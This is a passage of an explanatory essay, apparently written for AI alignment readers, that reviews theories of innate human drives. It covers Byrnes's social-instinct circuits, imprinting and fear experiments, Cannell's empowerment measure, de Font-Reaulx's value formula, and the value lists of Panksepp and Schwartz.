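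On its own, this rule would go wrong in two ways. First, someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared would learn to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the alarm also draws attention, so the spider replaces the daydream in the cortex before learning takes place. Second, each time someone merely imagined a spider, s would be 0 and the fear would weaken. Byrnes proposes that the learning rate drops to about zero when a person is imagining something and rises again when they look.

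*Social drives 1* (2025) adds that the prediction has to feed back into the reward. Otherwise a person could make a spider stop being unpleasant by closing their eyes. With the feedback, believing that a spider is near is itself unpleasant, so the person keeps treating the situation as bad.

Social drives need one more step. Byrnes thinks that faces, voices and ways of walking set off detectors for other members of the species, which switch on a signal meaning roughly "I am thinking of a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal turns attention away from the state of one's own body. A predictor that has learned what one's own stress feels like can then respond to another person's apparent stress. If the woman's boss looks worried, her steering subsystem receives two signals, one for how the meeting feels to her and one for how her boss seems to feel.

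Byrnes then proposes a circuit that turns the second report into reward. In simplified form,

r = a × f × p

where p is the pleasure or displeasure the other person seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how important the encounter feels. If her neighbour and her boss are both friends with f = 1, and both look miserable with p = −1, she might feel −0.3 about the neighbour and −0.9 about the boss, because more depends on the boss. For an enemy the sign changes, and misery becomes pleasant.

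The same circuit could produce a desire for approval. When somebody makes eye contact with her, it fires strongly, and at that moment the other person is very likely thinking about her. So she learns to want people to feel pleased with *her*, on top of wanting them to feel pleased. *Social drives 1* divides the results into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is not thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
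|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants her friend to be happy | Approval: she wants her friend to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants her enemy to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

One inherited circuit could thus underlie compassion, spite and much status-seeking, so the account appeals to anyone who hopes for a short list of generators. It also suggests why people differ. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely to a voice across the room would mostly learn to seek approval, while someone who responds to every distant voice and finds eye contact overwhelming would learn relatively more compassion.

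Researchers could test two predictions of this account. First, social instincts should respond directly to what others feel but not to what they see or think, because the steering subsystem has signals for arousal, temperature and pain but none for things like saxophones. Second, sympathy should have an unpleasant side effect. A friend's suffering is itself punishing, so people can escape it by helping, but also by looking away or by coming to see the friend as an enemy or as less than a person.

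Norms are harder for it to explain. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, a reader accepted that a wish for approval would make people follow norms, but asked why anyone would start punishing others for breaking them. Punishment wins approval only if onlookers already know what it signifies. Byrnes answered with an example of two sisters who get angry with each other because one wants pizza and the other wants sushi. Their anger has nothing to do with norms, but everyone else learns from it that anger is a sign of disapproval. People can then show that they value honesty, or baggy jeans, by getting angry with those who don't. This is plausible, but it requires a society in which the pattern already exists, so the inherited circuit still depends on culture as an input.

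Byrnes calls the detectors, the predictors and the division into two subsystems "rock-solid", and is less confident about the rest. The circuit for compassion and spite is the most speculative part. He told readers of *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, the cells for "friend" and "enemy" are still undiscovered, and are probably among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of the paper, still presents its answer as a sketch.

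### Newborns, chicks and snakes

Both theories predict that an animal without experience should respond to crude patterns and must learn the rest. The best-known test uses human faces. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved head-shaped patterns in front of 40 newborns whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple face than a face with scrambled features or a blank outline. Mark Johnson and colleagues found a similar result in 1991, and also found that the preference faded within the first two months, as if a later mechanism had replaced an early one.

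The early mechanism appears very crude. Francesca Simion and colleagues found that newborns also prefer patterns that look nothing like faces, if more of the elements are in the upper half. This fits Turner's view of what genes can specify. However, newborns may look at something without finding it rewarding. Pope guesses that the bias toward faces works through attention, by giving babies more to learn from people than from objects. If so, the list of generators must include attention biases as well as rewards and learning rules.

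Researchers can control a chick's experience much more strictly than a baby's. Soon after hatching, a chick imprints on a conspicuous moving object and follows it. The object is usually its mother, but it can also be a human or a red box. Johnson and Gabriel Horn kept chicks in the dark and then offered them a stuffed hen and other objects. The chicks developed a preference for the hen without ever having seen one, though they first needed some general stimulation, such as time in a running wheel. The preference depended mostly on the head and neck, and a stuffed duck or even a polecat attracted them about as much.

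Horn and colleagues also damaged a small region of the chick's forebrain that is needed for imprinting. The chicks no longer showed a learned attachment to an artificial object, but they still preferred the stuffed hen. The learned and unlearned preferences therefore depend on different parts of the brain, as one would expect from Byrnes's division. However, chicks are distant relatives of humans, and their forebrains differ a good deal from the human cortex.

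Turner's critics see imprinting as proof that evolution got around information inaccessibility. A simple detector picks out something large that moves nearby, learning builds a detailed representation of that thing, and the attachment passes to the representation, so the chick follows its own mother and no other hen. Turner answers that the senses can detect movement and size, so nothing was inaccessible in this case. Both descriptions are accurate, and both imply that the method works only if the senses supply a reliable cue while the animal is learning. A mother provides such a cue, and the faces and smells of a family may too, but it is much harder to think of one for a sunk cost.

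Fear shows a similar mixture. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described experiments on a "visual cliff", a sheet of strong glass with a patterned surface directly under one half and a sharp drop under the other. Chicks less than a day old never stepped out over the drop. Of 36 babies aged 6 to 14 months, 27 left the central board. All 27 crawled onto the shallow side at least once, but only three crawled onto the deep side. These babies could already crawl, however. When Joseph Campos and colleagues later lowered babies of the same age over the deep side, only the hearts of those with experience of moving about sped up. Chicks seem to hatch with a caution about heights that human babies must largely acquire.

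Fear of snakes appears to be partly inherited and partly learned. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys edited videos in which another monkey appeared terrified of either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake video became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower video did not become afraid of flowers. Monkeys that inherited a complete fear of snakes would not have needed the video, and monkeys that learned without any bias should have come to fear the flowers as well. An inherited detector that makes snakes easier to notice, combined with a predictor that learns from other animals' alarm, would explain both results.

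The evidence on social drives is thinner. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites experiments in which rats release a trapped companion from a tube. In experiments by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, rats freed strangers of their own strain but generally not those of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised from birth among another strain helped strangers of that strain and not of their own. Rats evidently learn which others to treat as friends, as Byrnes's account requires. But he acknowledges that the helping itself might have a simpler cause that doesn't involve reading another's feelings, such as an innate liking for the sound of a contented rat.

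### Bodies that came before brains

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks Turner's argument starts too late in the history of life. Organisms without any neurons find food, avoid danger and reproduce. Their cells also cooperate to build a body of the right shape, which requires elaborate regulation. So by the time the cortex evolved, genes already specified many goals, along with the chemistry to pursue them. Evolution only had to connect the cortex to these older systems, rather than find "danger" or "food" among the concepts of a newly learned model of the world.

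Kulveit argues that interoception, the sense of the body's own state, connects learned concepts to evolutionarily old bodily reactions. The cortex learns to predict heartbeat, hunger and tension just as it learns to predict sights and sounds. Through this prediction, it learns that the thought of a stranger with a weapon sets off an old bodily reaction, so its concept of danger is tied to the body from the start. In the case of hunger, genes in effect fix the expectation of not being hungry, and the learner finds out about larders, shops and recipes while trying to fulfill it.

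Turner conceded that his essay should have discussed these older circuits, but asked how anyone knows that they give genes access to *abstract* concepts. Kulveit's example of a reaction to an armed stranger shows that a thought can affect the body, which Turner never denied. It does not show that the body can distinguish the thought of death from other frightening thoughts.

Kulveit and Byrnes use different terms for a similar mechanism, in which a learner's concepts acquire value by predicting signals from evolutionarily older parts of the organism. In Byrnes's account, many of those signals come from detectors for things outside the body, such as spiders and faces, while Kulveit thinks genes specify goals mostly through the body's own state. The body therefore matters more in Kulveit's account, which bears on the thyroid objection in the previous section. If bodily signals such as hunger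 or a racing heart are the main way genes give concepts their value, an engineer could not treat them as just more data. The organs that produce them would belong with the generators, and a list of only rewards and learning rules would be incomplete.

A commenter on Turner's essay proposed a test of how specific genetic control is, whatever its mechanism. Researchers could look for a genetic difference whose only effect on behaviour is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. If one exists, genes can influence something as specific as that concept, however indirectly. If every variant that affects ambition also affects sleep, appetite or sensitivity to pain, the control is less specific, as Turner supposes. The commenter noted that the difficulty would be showing that an effect is isolated.

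## Can one or two basic drives explain most of what people want?

People seek power in many forms, such as money and rank, and they might not need a separate genetic mechanism for each. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI alignment, argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that one drive underlies most of them. He traces ambition, curiosity, the pursuit of status and even fun to empowerment, which is the amount of influence an agent's actions can have on its future. The main exceptions he allows are sexual attraction and the love and altruism that tie people to family and allies.

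Cannell estimates that people take about 32 years to reproduce, or 10^11 cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, and thinks no brain could plan that far ahead. Evolution therefore needed a goal that an animal could pursue today and that would usually help it reproduce later. Having plenty of options is such a goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even if they have no bottle to open and don't know whether owning one leads to more children.

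### Measuring control in bits

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, turned this idea into a formula. They treated an agent's actions as messages to its own future, and asked how much information such a message could carry:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state that results. The agent chooses among the possible sequences with probabilities p(a). I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the resulting state reveals about which actions the agent took:

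I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a, s) log₂ [p(s′|a, s) / p(s′|s)]

The sum runs over all sequences and all resulting states, and p(s′|s) is the overall probability of ending in s′. Because the formula takes the maximum over p(a), it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

If each action always has the same outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Imagine an agent on a square grid that can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. In the open, it can reach five different cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With two steps, it can reach 13 cells in the open (3.70 bits) and six from the corner (2.58 bits). An agent that maximises empowerment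 will therefore leave the corner without being told that corners are bad.

Unreliable actions give an agent less control. A switch that always turns a lamp on or off as intended gives its user 1 bit of control. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, the figure falls to 0.53 bits. A hundred actions that all have the same result give no control. A dead agent has no control either, so the formula, like Pope's argument in the previous section, accounts for a fear of death without a special gene for it.

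Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. With five steps, an agent in the open has 5.93 bits. This drops to as little as 5.86 near a box it cannot move, because the box blocks some paths. If the agent can push the box, the figure rises to as much as 7.79, because different routes leave the box in different places, but pushing adds nothing if the agent cannot perceive the box.

Money gives its owner more options, as a pushable box does for the agent on the grid. Someone who can afford any one of four cakes has 2 bits of choice, and with enough money for any one of sixteen, they have 4. Status lets a person act through other people as well. If the agent on the grid has five possible moves and a helper will carry out any one of four requests at the same time, the agent can bring about 5 × 4 = 20 different outcomes, or 4.32 bits. Cannell argues that in a society, much of a person's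 control over the future depends on others, so a drive for control becomes a drive for influence. It also leads to curiosity, because an agent can do little to steer the world until it has learned what its actions do. He argues that video games are fun because they offer unusually concentrated doses of control.

Simulations give the idea some support. Cannell cites artificial agents that moved to the centres of rooms, used keys, escaped predators and learned to walk, guided by little more than an approximation of this formula. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several agents at once. In its simulations, two agents joined by a tendon and a flock each settled into characteristic forms of group organisation. An empowerment drive can therefore produce a kind of social behaviour, though flocking is very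 different from a person's concern for what others think.

### What the formula needs before it can predict anything

Whoever uses the formula has to decide which differences between states count. If the woman who bakes honey cake could not taste the difference between honey and sugar, a shop that sold both kinds of cake would give her no more options than a shop that sold one. Empowerment also doesn't measure how good the options are. A prisoner who may choose among eight identical-looking but separate cells has 3 bits of choice, while a woman who may visit any one of four friends has 2. People would rather have the friends, so something other than the number of options must explain their preference.

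Cannell also acknowledges that the formula counts options nobody could find. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and you are physically able to type it. Under the formula, that fortune is as much within your reach as the money in your bank account. He suggests counting only the states that an agent is likely to reach, given a realistic model of its own abilities. This is sensible, but the generator then depends on a learned model of the self and the world, so the formula no longer contains everything a designer would have to supply.

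Curiosity is hard to derive from empowerment. Salge and colleagues stress that they did not design empowerment to make agents explore. An agent that knows little about its surroundings but has plenty of control over them still scores high on this measure. They regard empowerment and curiosity as complements. Cannell acknowledges that the two can conflict, because a curious agent looks for surprises and an agent in control has few. He suggests that an intelligent agent seeks surprise first and control later.

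In simulations in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), each motive had advantages in particular settings, but agents that combined them did better than agents with only one. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) summarises a proof that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is roughly how much the world influences it. A creature that learns as well as acts must balance the two, and maximising empowerment alone does not determine how. Cannell often treats curiosity and empowerment as a pair, and says he is unsure which better describes human learning. Even two drives may be too few. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) sorts current theories into three families, based on rewards for prediction error, for variety of experience and for competence, and notes that the full set of motives behind animals' spontaneous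 behaviour is still unknown.

### What people do when nobody sets a goal

People seem to enjoy control. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), people in a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. In an alchemy game studied by Brändle and colleagues, adults tended to create the elements that made the most further combinations possible.

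Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used a richer setting. Adults and children played Crafter, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and fend off monsters, for up to 20 minutes. They saw no score and were not told what to aim for. The researchers measured how varied each player's visited states were (entropy), how much new information the player gathered (information gain), and how much empowerment the player experienced. Players who explored more successfully had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, which fits Cannell's sequence of surprise first and control later.

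However, the correlation may be weak evidence about motive. The researchers estimated empowerment from what each player had tried, and counted untried actions as if their results were random. Anyone who tries more things and learns what they do will therefore score higher, whatever their reason for playing. For example, the researchers rewarded one kind of AI agent for achievements in the game and another for novelty. Neither kind was rewarded for empowerment, but after a million steps of practice both had more of it than the children.

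*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, the journal version of the study, describes a finding by Melnikoff and colleagues that bears more directly on motive. They found that empowerment went with "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery. If control feels good in itself, it may well be one of the things human brains find rewarding. But that would make it one drive among several, and Cannell's argument requires it to be the main one.

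### Byrnes's case for separate drives

Byrnes asked Cannell what he meant by deriving status and fun from empowerment. Cannell could have meant that people are born wanting empowerment and learn that status helps them get it, or that evolution made people want status from birth because status tends to empower them. Cannell answered that he mostly meant the second, since brains can only approximate empowerment.

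This answer concedes a lot, because if the approximations are separate drives, then empowerment describes what they have in common and does not replace them. Byrnes draws a comparison with the fear of heights, which we can call an approximation to empowerment or, equally, to reproductive success, though neither description explains how the fear works. It also matters whether people want empowerment itself or the things that approximate it. Byrnes insists that people want fun as an end in itself, and would still want it if it gave them no control over anything.

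Cannell later took the other side on status, though, saying that children learn to want it. Byrnes replied that a habit which increases empowerment can have any of three origins. People may have an innate drive for it, as they do for breathing. They may have learned from experience that it leads to good things, as with checking the weather forecast before going out. Or they may have worked this out by reasoning or heard it from other people, which is how most people come to avoid prison without having been there. Cannell's general drive for empowerment would operate through learning from experience, by making control one of the "good things" that people learn to get. An observer who sees only that people do what empowers them cannot tell which origin is responsible.

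Byrnes therefore looks for cases in which the behaviour brings no benefit. People feel envy, anger and a desire for revenge towards fictional characters, and even towards objects. Hating the villain of a novel gives the reader no control over anything. If these feelings were only learned tactics, readers should be able to drop them. Byrnes concedes that a learner might pick up a simple rule and miss the exceptions, but he thinks an innate reaction is more likely.

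Byrnes also looks for signs that the brain has machinery dedicated to a particular drive. People everywhere laugh, and other animals have equivalents of laughter. Rats without a cortex still play with one another. An injection of AgRP, a neuropeptide (a small protein that nerve cells use as a signal), makes an animal hungry. This is good evidence for play and hunger, but Cannell had always accepted that hunger is innate. They disagreed most about status. Byrnes knew of no brain region whose stimulation makes people feel important, and he asked readers to tell him of one. He relied more on genetic differences in how much people care about status. Cannell replied that genes could produce such differences indirectly, for example by giving one child more curiosity and another more desire for control.

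A general drive for power also has trouble explaining what young animals do. Byrnes gives the example of putting a lock pick in your pocket in the morning. It might make you more powerful in a city, but it is useless on a remote mountain, and a policeman who finds it may arrest you. Its value depends on where you'll be that afternoon, which an adult can guess and a newborn cannot. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly, long before they can fly, while newborn humans don't, even though flapping is useless to both at that age. Byrnes concludes that bats have an innate drive to flap, as babies have innate drives to grasp and stand, though he had not checked whether bats raised away from other bats still flap.

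### Cannell's answers

Cannell replied that an empowerment drive doesn't require knowledge of the future. An animal estimates its options from what it already knows, so a baby starts with what is nearest, such as her own flailing limbs. He said bats flap and babies flail because their arms have different shapes, though bats might also have some inherited wiring. He thinks babies come to care about people in the same way. A baby's learning system cannot distinguish between the position of her arm and the beliefs of her mother. Both are hidden causes of what happens to her, so she tries to control both. She begins to care about status when she learns that her mother's opinion of her determines whether she gets a biscuit.

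Cannell's best example is a young dog and cat in his household. The dog chases the cat and pins it to the floor. He argues that the cat dislikes this because it has hardly any options when pinned, and so it learns to prefer places from which it can jump onto a table or hide behind a couch. A single drive for control explains this more simply than a separate fear of every position in which an animal might be trapped. Cannell admits that this drive does not explain why both animals hold back their claws and teeth, which he attributes to something like empathy.

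Byrnes accepted that a pinned cat would want to escape, but asked why the cat and dog start play-fighting when they could lie on the couch. Play-fighting makes them better fighters as adults, but they do not know that. He suggested that Cannell sometimes argued from what actually empowers an animal, though a drive can only act on what the animal has come to believe is empowering. Cannell's reply explains why a cat tries to escape once caught, but does not really explain why it goes looking for the dog.

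Byrnes also proposed a compromise in which a general drive works together with a few specific ones. A learner with a general drive for control and an extra reward for standing up should learn to walk faster than one with only the general drive, so evolution had a reason to provide both. Human babies make stepping movements long before they can walk, which suggests that evolution did provide both. Cannell replied that babies are slow to learn to walk and that humans are born with far fewer motor skills than rats or cats.

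Cannell and Byrnes disagree less about the number of drives than the title of Cannell's essay suggests. Cannell thought Byrnes's estimate of thousands of lines of pseudocode for the human reward function sounded reasonable. He accepts that hunger, thirst, pain, fear, anger and sexual attraction are innate, as is the capacity for empathy. He thinks the bodily drives matter less because they are soon satisfied and so cannot train most of a brain. His claim is about which drives do most of the training, so it is compatible with a fairly long list of them.

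The usefulness of control also doesn't show that people have a drive for it. Cannell argues that almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, a claim known as instrumental convergence. If he is right, people who cared only about their children, or only about God, would also want money and influence. The more generally useful control is, the less we need a special drive to explain why people pursue power. Byrnes, for example, says he likes money because he has used it to get other things he likes.

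People also give up options for other things they want. One commenter on Cannell's essay mentioned tourists who go deep underwater in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. The woman who invites guests on Saturday gives up her evening, her flour and some of her money. A person who only maximised options would do none of these things. Cannell accepts that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want. Empowerment can help explain why people everywhere want health, money and freedom, but it is much less useful for explaining what they want them for.

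### Deriving values from other values

Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, shortens the list of values without looking for one master drive. He argues that people hold most of their values because of other values, and that an observer can work out the connections. For example, anyone could guess that you don't want a scorpion in your bedroom, though you have probably never had to show it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the many values that people never reveal by their behaviour.

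His answer is to calculate the value of an outcome o from its effects:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what the person cares about in o for its own sake. Each xᵢ is another outcome that o makes more or less likely, and Impact is the difference o makes to the person's expectations:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities P are the person's own beliefs. His example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks her risk is 5% with the vaccine and 20% without. With the vaccine she expects −100 × 0.05 = −5, and without it −100 × 0.20 = −20. The impact is −5 − (−20) = +15. If she has no feelings about vaccination itself, r is 0 and being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. If she hates needles and r is −4, it is worth 11.

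If Miriam is already immune to flu, the vaccine makes no difference, so its value to her is 0. Its value to her is also 0 if she isn't immune but believes a rumour that the vaccine doesn't work. Two neighbours who dread flu equally can therefore disagree about vaccination. When people's values differ because their beliefs differ, a model has to include whatever shaped those beliefs, which is often culture.

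People who get vaccinated may already be at higher risk, so de Font-Reaulx would have the formula count only what vaccination *causes*, not what it is a sign of. The sum should also include each effect only once. If 40 of the 100 points against flu come from a lost week of work, that loss is already part of V(flu). Counting it again as a separate effect of going unvaccinated would raise the value of the vaccine from 15 to 21.

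### Where the basic values come from

De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex. His formula does reduce them, since anyone who knows Miriam's basic values and her beliefs can work out what she would think of a new vaccine, or of a catastrophe that has never happened. But much of the complexity moves into her beliefs about what causes what, which take a lifetime to acquire, and the rest stays in r.

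The formula does not restrict r, so it works for a person with two basic values or two thousand. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises for his health, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no further reason for hating pain. But de Font-Reaulx thinks pleasure and pain have turned out to be an implausible basis for all human valuing. He compares r to the reward function in reinforcement learning, but does not propose what r contains. Evolution presumably selected whatever part of r is innate, but this does not tell us how many basic values there are.

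His examples suggest that a few shared ends are a better guide to what people fear than to what they love. A scorpion threatens health and bodily safety, which nearly everyone cares about, so we can predict that a stranger would not want one in the bedroom. But he also mentions people who care whether Liverpool score, whether the tiger survives and whether someone proves Fermat's last theorem. A goal for Liverpool does nothing for most fans' health or income. To predict that a particular woman cares about it, we would already have to know that she supports the team, which is the value we were trying to derive.

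Comparing r to a reward function also hides the fact that an adult's r is partly learned. The woman with her grandmother's recipe may first have baked honey cake because it pleased her family. Suppose a shop now sells an identical cake that would please her guests just as much and save her an afternoon. If she still wants to bake, she cares about baking for its own sake, and r(baking) is above zero. She acquired that value in the way Sotala describes rather than being born with it, so a list of her basic values would not be a list of generators.

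We could combine the two proposals by making empowerment the only entry in r. Miriam would still want her vaccination, because a week in bed with flu would leave her with few options. She might even want the tiger to survive, in case she ever wished to see one. But she would have no reason to sit up all night with a dying friend who could never return the favor. Cannell adds altruism to his list to cover cases like this one, and each such addition needs its own evidence.

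## How are longer lists of basic values drawn from psychology and evolution?

One or two drives can't easily explain why a woman sits up all night with a dying friend, so some researchers start from longer lists of basic values. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, start with the emotions humans share with other mammals. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist, derives ten basic values from what people need to survive and live together. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to predict seven moral rules. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay online by December 2025, proposes that human values simply are the preferences evolution gave nearly everyone.

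| List | What it counts | Where it comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarma and Hay | Seven emotional systems, to which cognition and culture add the rest | Research on mammals' brains | Electrical stimulation of the brain |
| Schwartz | Ten kinds of goal | Three requirements of human life | Questionnaires in dozens of countries |
| Curry and colleagues | Seven kinds of behaviour that people call good | Game theory | Ethnographies of 60 societies, later of 256 |
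| *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* | Preferences that most people share | Evolutionary theory | Whatever evolutionary psychologists find |

A category on such a list may appear in every society without being a generator. Builders in rainy places all over the world have independently arrived at sloping roofs because rain runs off them, not because people inherit a drive to slope roofs. Similarly, every society might come to praise courage because every society has needed defending. To show that a category is also a generator, a researcher has to find something in people that they did not learn, and show that their values change when it changes.

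### Emotional systems shared with other mammals

Sarma and Hay want an AI to learn what people value by watching them, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Such an AI needs a first guess about those values, and a good guess reduces the number of examples it needs and the harm it does while learning. With a bad guess, a household robot might learn that the family pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. To improve the guess, they divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. In the learning equation from the first section, mammalian values would belong mostly to the reward function r and cognition to the learning rule L. Cultural evolution is part of the input x, so the division covers more than generators.

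The mammalian part comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who distinguished seven emotional systems and capitalized their names to set them apart from the everyday words. SEEKING drives exploration, such as the search for food, and helps the other systems work. RAGE directs an animal against a threat, while FEAR makes it freeze and then flee. LUST leads to courtship, and CARE to tenderness towards the young. PANIC/GRIEF is the distress of a young animal separated from its mother. PLAY produces mock fights in which animals take turns winning. Sarma and Hay list brain regions for each system, mostly deep below the cortex. CARE, for example, involves part of the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin. The regions for PLAY are the least certain.

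Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, relies heavily on experiments in which researchers pass a weak current into a small area of the brain. At certain places below the cortex, the current sets off a powerful, unlearned emotional reaction. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes an early example from Panksepp's dissertation, in which he could make rats either attack another rat in a fury or quietly bite a mouse, as a predator would. The rats worked to turn off the current that produced the fury, but worked to get more of the current that produced the quiet bite. Researchers later attributed the quiet bite to SEEKING.

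Of the evidence behind the four lists, Panksepp's comes closest to showing a generator producing behaviour. He changed something inside the animal, and its behaviour changed. The rats' choices also indicate that one state was aversive and the other rewarding, as the definition of an innate drive requires.

Other neuroscientists accept that such currents have dramatic effects but doubt that they reveal seven basic emotions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues this from Edmund Rolls's theory. On this theory, a circuit can make an animal flee in a fixed way without any emotion. Emotions matter when an animal has to choose an action to reach a goal, and they differ according to the reward or punishment at stake, how it depends on events, and what the animal can do about it. Suppose the woman's guests cancel on Saturday afternoon. She may be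 angry if she could still persuade them to come, and merely sad if she could not. On Rolls's view, the same missed reward can produce either feeling, so "rage" and "grief" would name results. The generators would be the unlearned rewards and punishments, and there could be many more than seven.

The rat experiments partly address the point about fixed reactions, because a rat that works to switch off a current is choosing an action to reach a goal. They do not show that seven is the right number. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025) describes a continuing dispute between theories like Panksepp's and dimensional theories, which place every emotion on a few scales such as pleasantness and arousal. Fear and rage are close together on those two scales because both are unpleasant and agitated. *Bridging the Gap* (2022) warns that applying a word like "fear" loosely to a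 rat suggests a human-like feeling. This matters less for a theory of generators than for a theory of consciousness, because a circuit can train an animal whatever the animal feels.

Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) report in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further, suggesting that people construct their emotions largely through social inference and that much of the research on animals rests on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods. Without trying to refute her, they asked researchers to identify the findings the field most depends on and to repeat those experiments before anyone designs an AI around them.

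The border between inheritance and culture is also uncertain. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, offer another division, which adds reward systems that humans have elaborated in their own way. These include family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift-giving. In the earlier version, gift-giving would have had to come from cognition or culture. They call the new division possible and non-exclusive, and cite no experiment that would decide between it and the earlier one. We therefore still don't know whether the woman's pleasure in giving away her cake has its own circuit, which is the kind of question a list of generators is supposed to answer.

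Even if all seven systems exist, they explain only part of the values humans share. Cats have the same systems but do not care about fairness or God. According to *Toward a Machine Learning Predictive-Oriented Approach to Complement Explanatory Modeling*, which uses Panksepp's model for a psychiatric questionnaire, the systems have only weak links to things in the world at the start of childhood, and individual experience and culture then build those links. This fits Turner's view that genes cannot refer directly to what a brain has yet to learn. CARE may explain why nearly all parents love their children, but what else people love depends on what they encounter.

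Sarma and Hay hope that common roots will make some conflicts easier to settle. They imagine two friends choosing a restaurant, where one asks for Indian food and the other for Italian. If the first really wants spices and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will please both. Many quarrels may be like this. But two mothers who each want the last place at a good school for their own child disagree because they have the same value, which comes from the same inherited system.

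### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz classifies goals rather than emotions. His ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He thinks they are probably universal because they help people meet three requirements: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the needs of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. People have to talk about these requirements to cooperate, and they think and talk about them in the form of values. For example, hedonism reflects bodily needs and the pleasure of satisfying them, and conformity reflects a group's need for its members to restrain impulses that would disrupt it.

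The three requirements do not determine how many values there should be. *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, an early statement of the theory, derived eight values from them, including one called maturity, and a later version of the theory has nineteen. Schwartz regards values as a continuum, so he can divide them more or less finely. This is not a defect in a classification, but the number of circuits or learning rules in a brain does not depend on where a psychologist draws the boundaries.

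Schwartz's more distinctive claim is that the ten values form a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Achievement and power are opposite benevolence and universalism, while self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition. For example, achievement conflicts with benevolence when a woman has to choose between spending Saturday preparing a talk that may win her a promotion and spending it cooking for her friends.

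The European Social Survey measures these values with a method that goes back to Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*. Interviewers read out 21 short descriptions of people and ask respondents how similar each person is to them. Researchers can then draw a map on which two values lie close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. Resonate's *Cross-Cultural Evidence for the Theory of Basic Values* reports that studies of representative samples from 37 countries found the main oppositions between values almost everywhere. Individuals' priorities differed considerably, but the values ranked highest were surprisingly similar across societies. Resonate sells consumer data, so its summary is no substitute for an independent review.

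Some of the opposition can come from arithmetic. Certain people call everything important, and researchers often correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from that person's ratings. The ten corrected scores then add up to zero, so a high score on one value requires lower scores elsewhere. If all ten vary equally, the average correlation between two different values must be

−1 / (10 − 1) ≈ −0.11

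even if everyone answers at random. But this calculation does not favour any particular pair. It cannot explain why power and universalism end up on opposite sides in one country after another, so the circle seems to be a real discovery about how people's priorities hang together.

This pattern could arise without an inherited circuit for each value, however. Time and money that people spend on their own advancement are not available for others, in Norway or in Ghana. Anyone who has to choose between the two will tend to treat them as competing, whatever made them care about either. Schwartz's three requirements likewise explain what values are good for, but not how people acquire them. A group that neglects its safety may not survive, so the groups that still exist will mostly value security. Their members may have inherited a cautious temperament or learned caution from their parents, which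 are different causes in the formula V = F(G, E, C, chance).

His list is more useful for describing differences than for explaining them. Because people everywhere can rank the same ten goals, researchers can compare countries, follow changes in priorities over time, or test how closely twins agree.

### Seven moral rules from game theory

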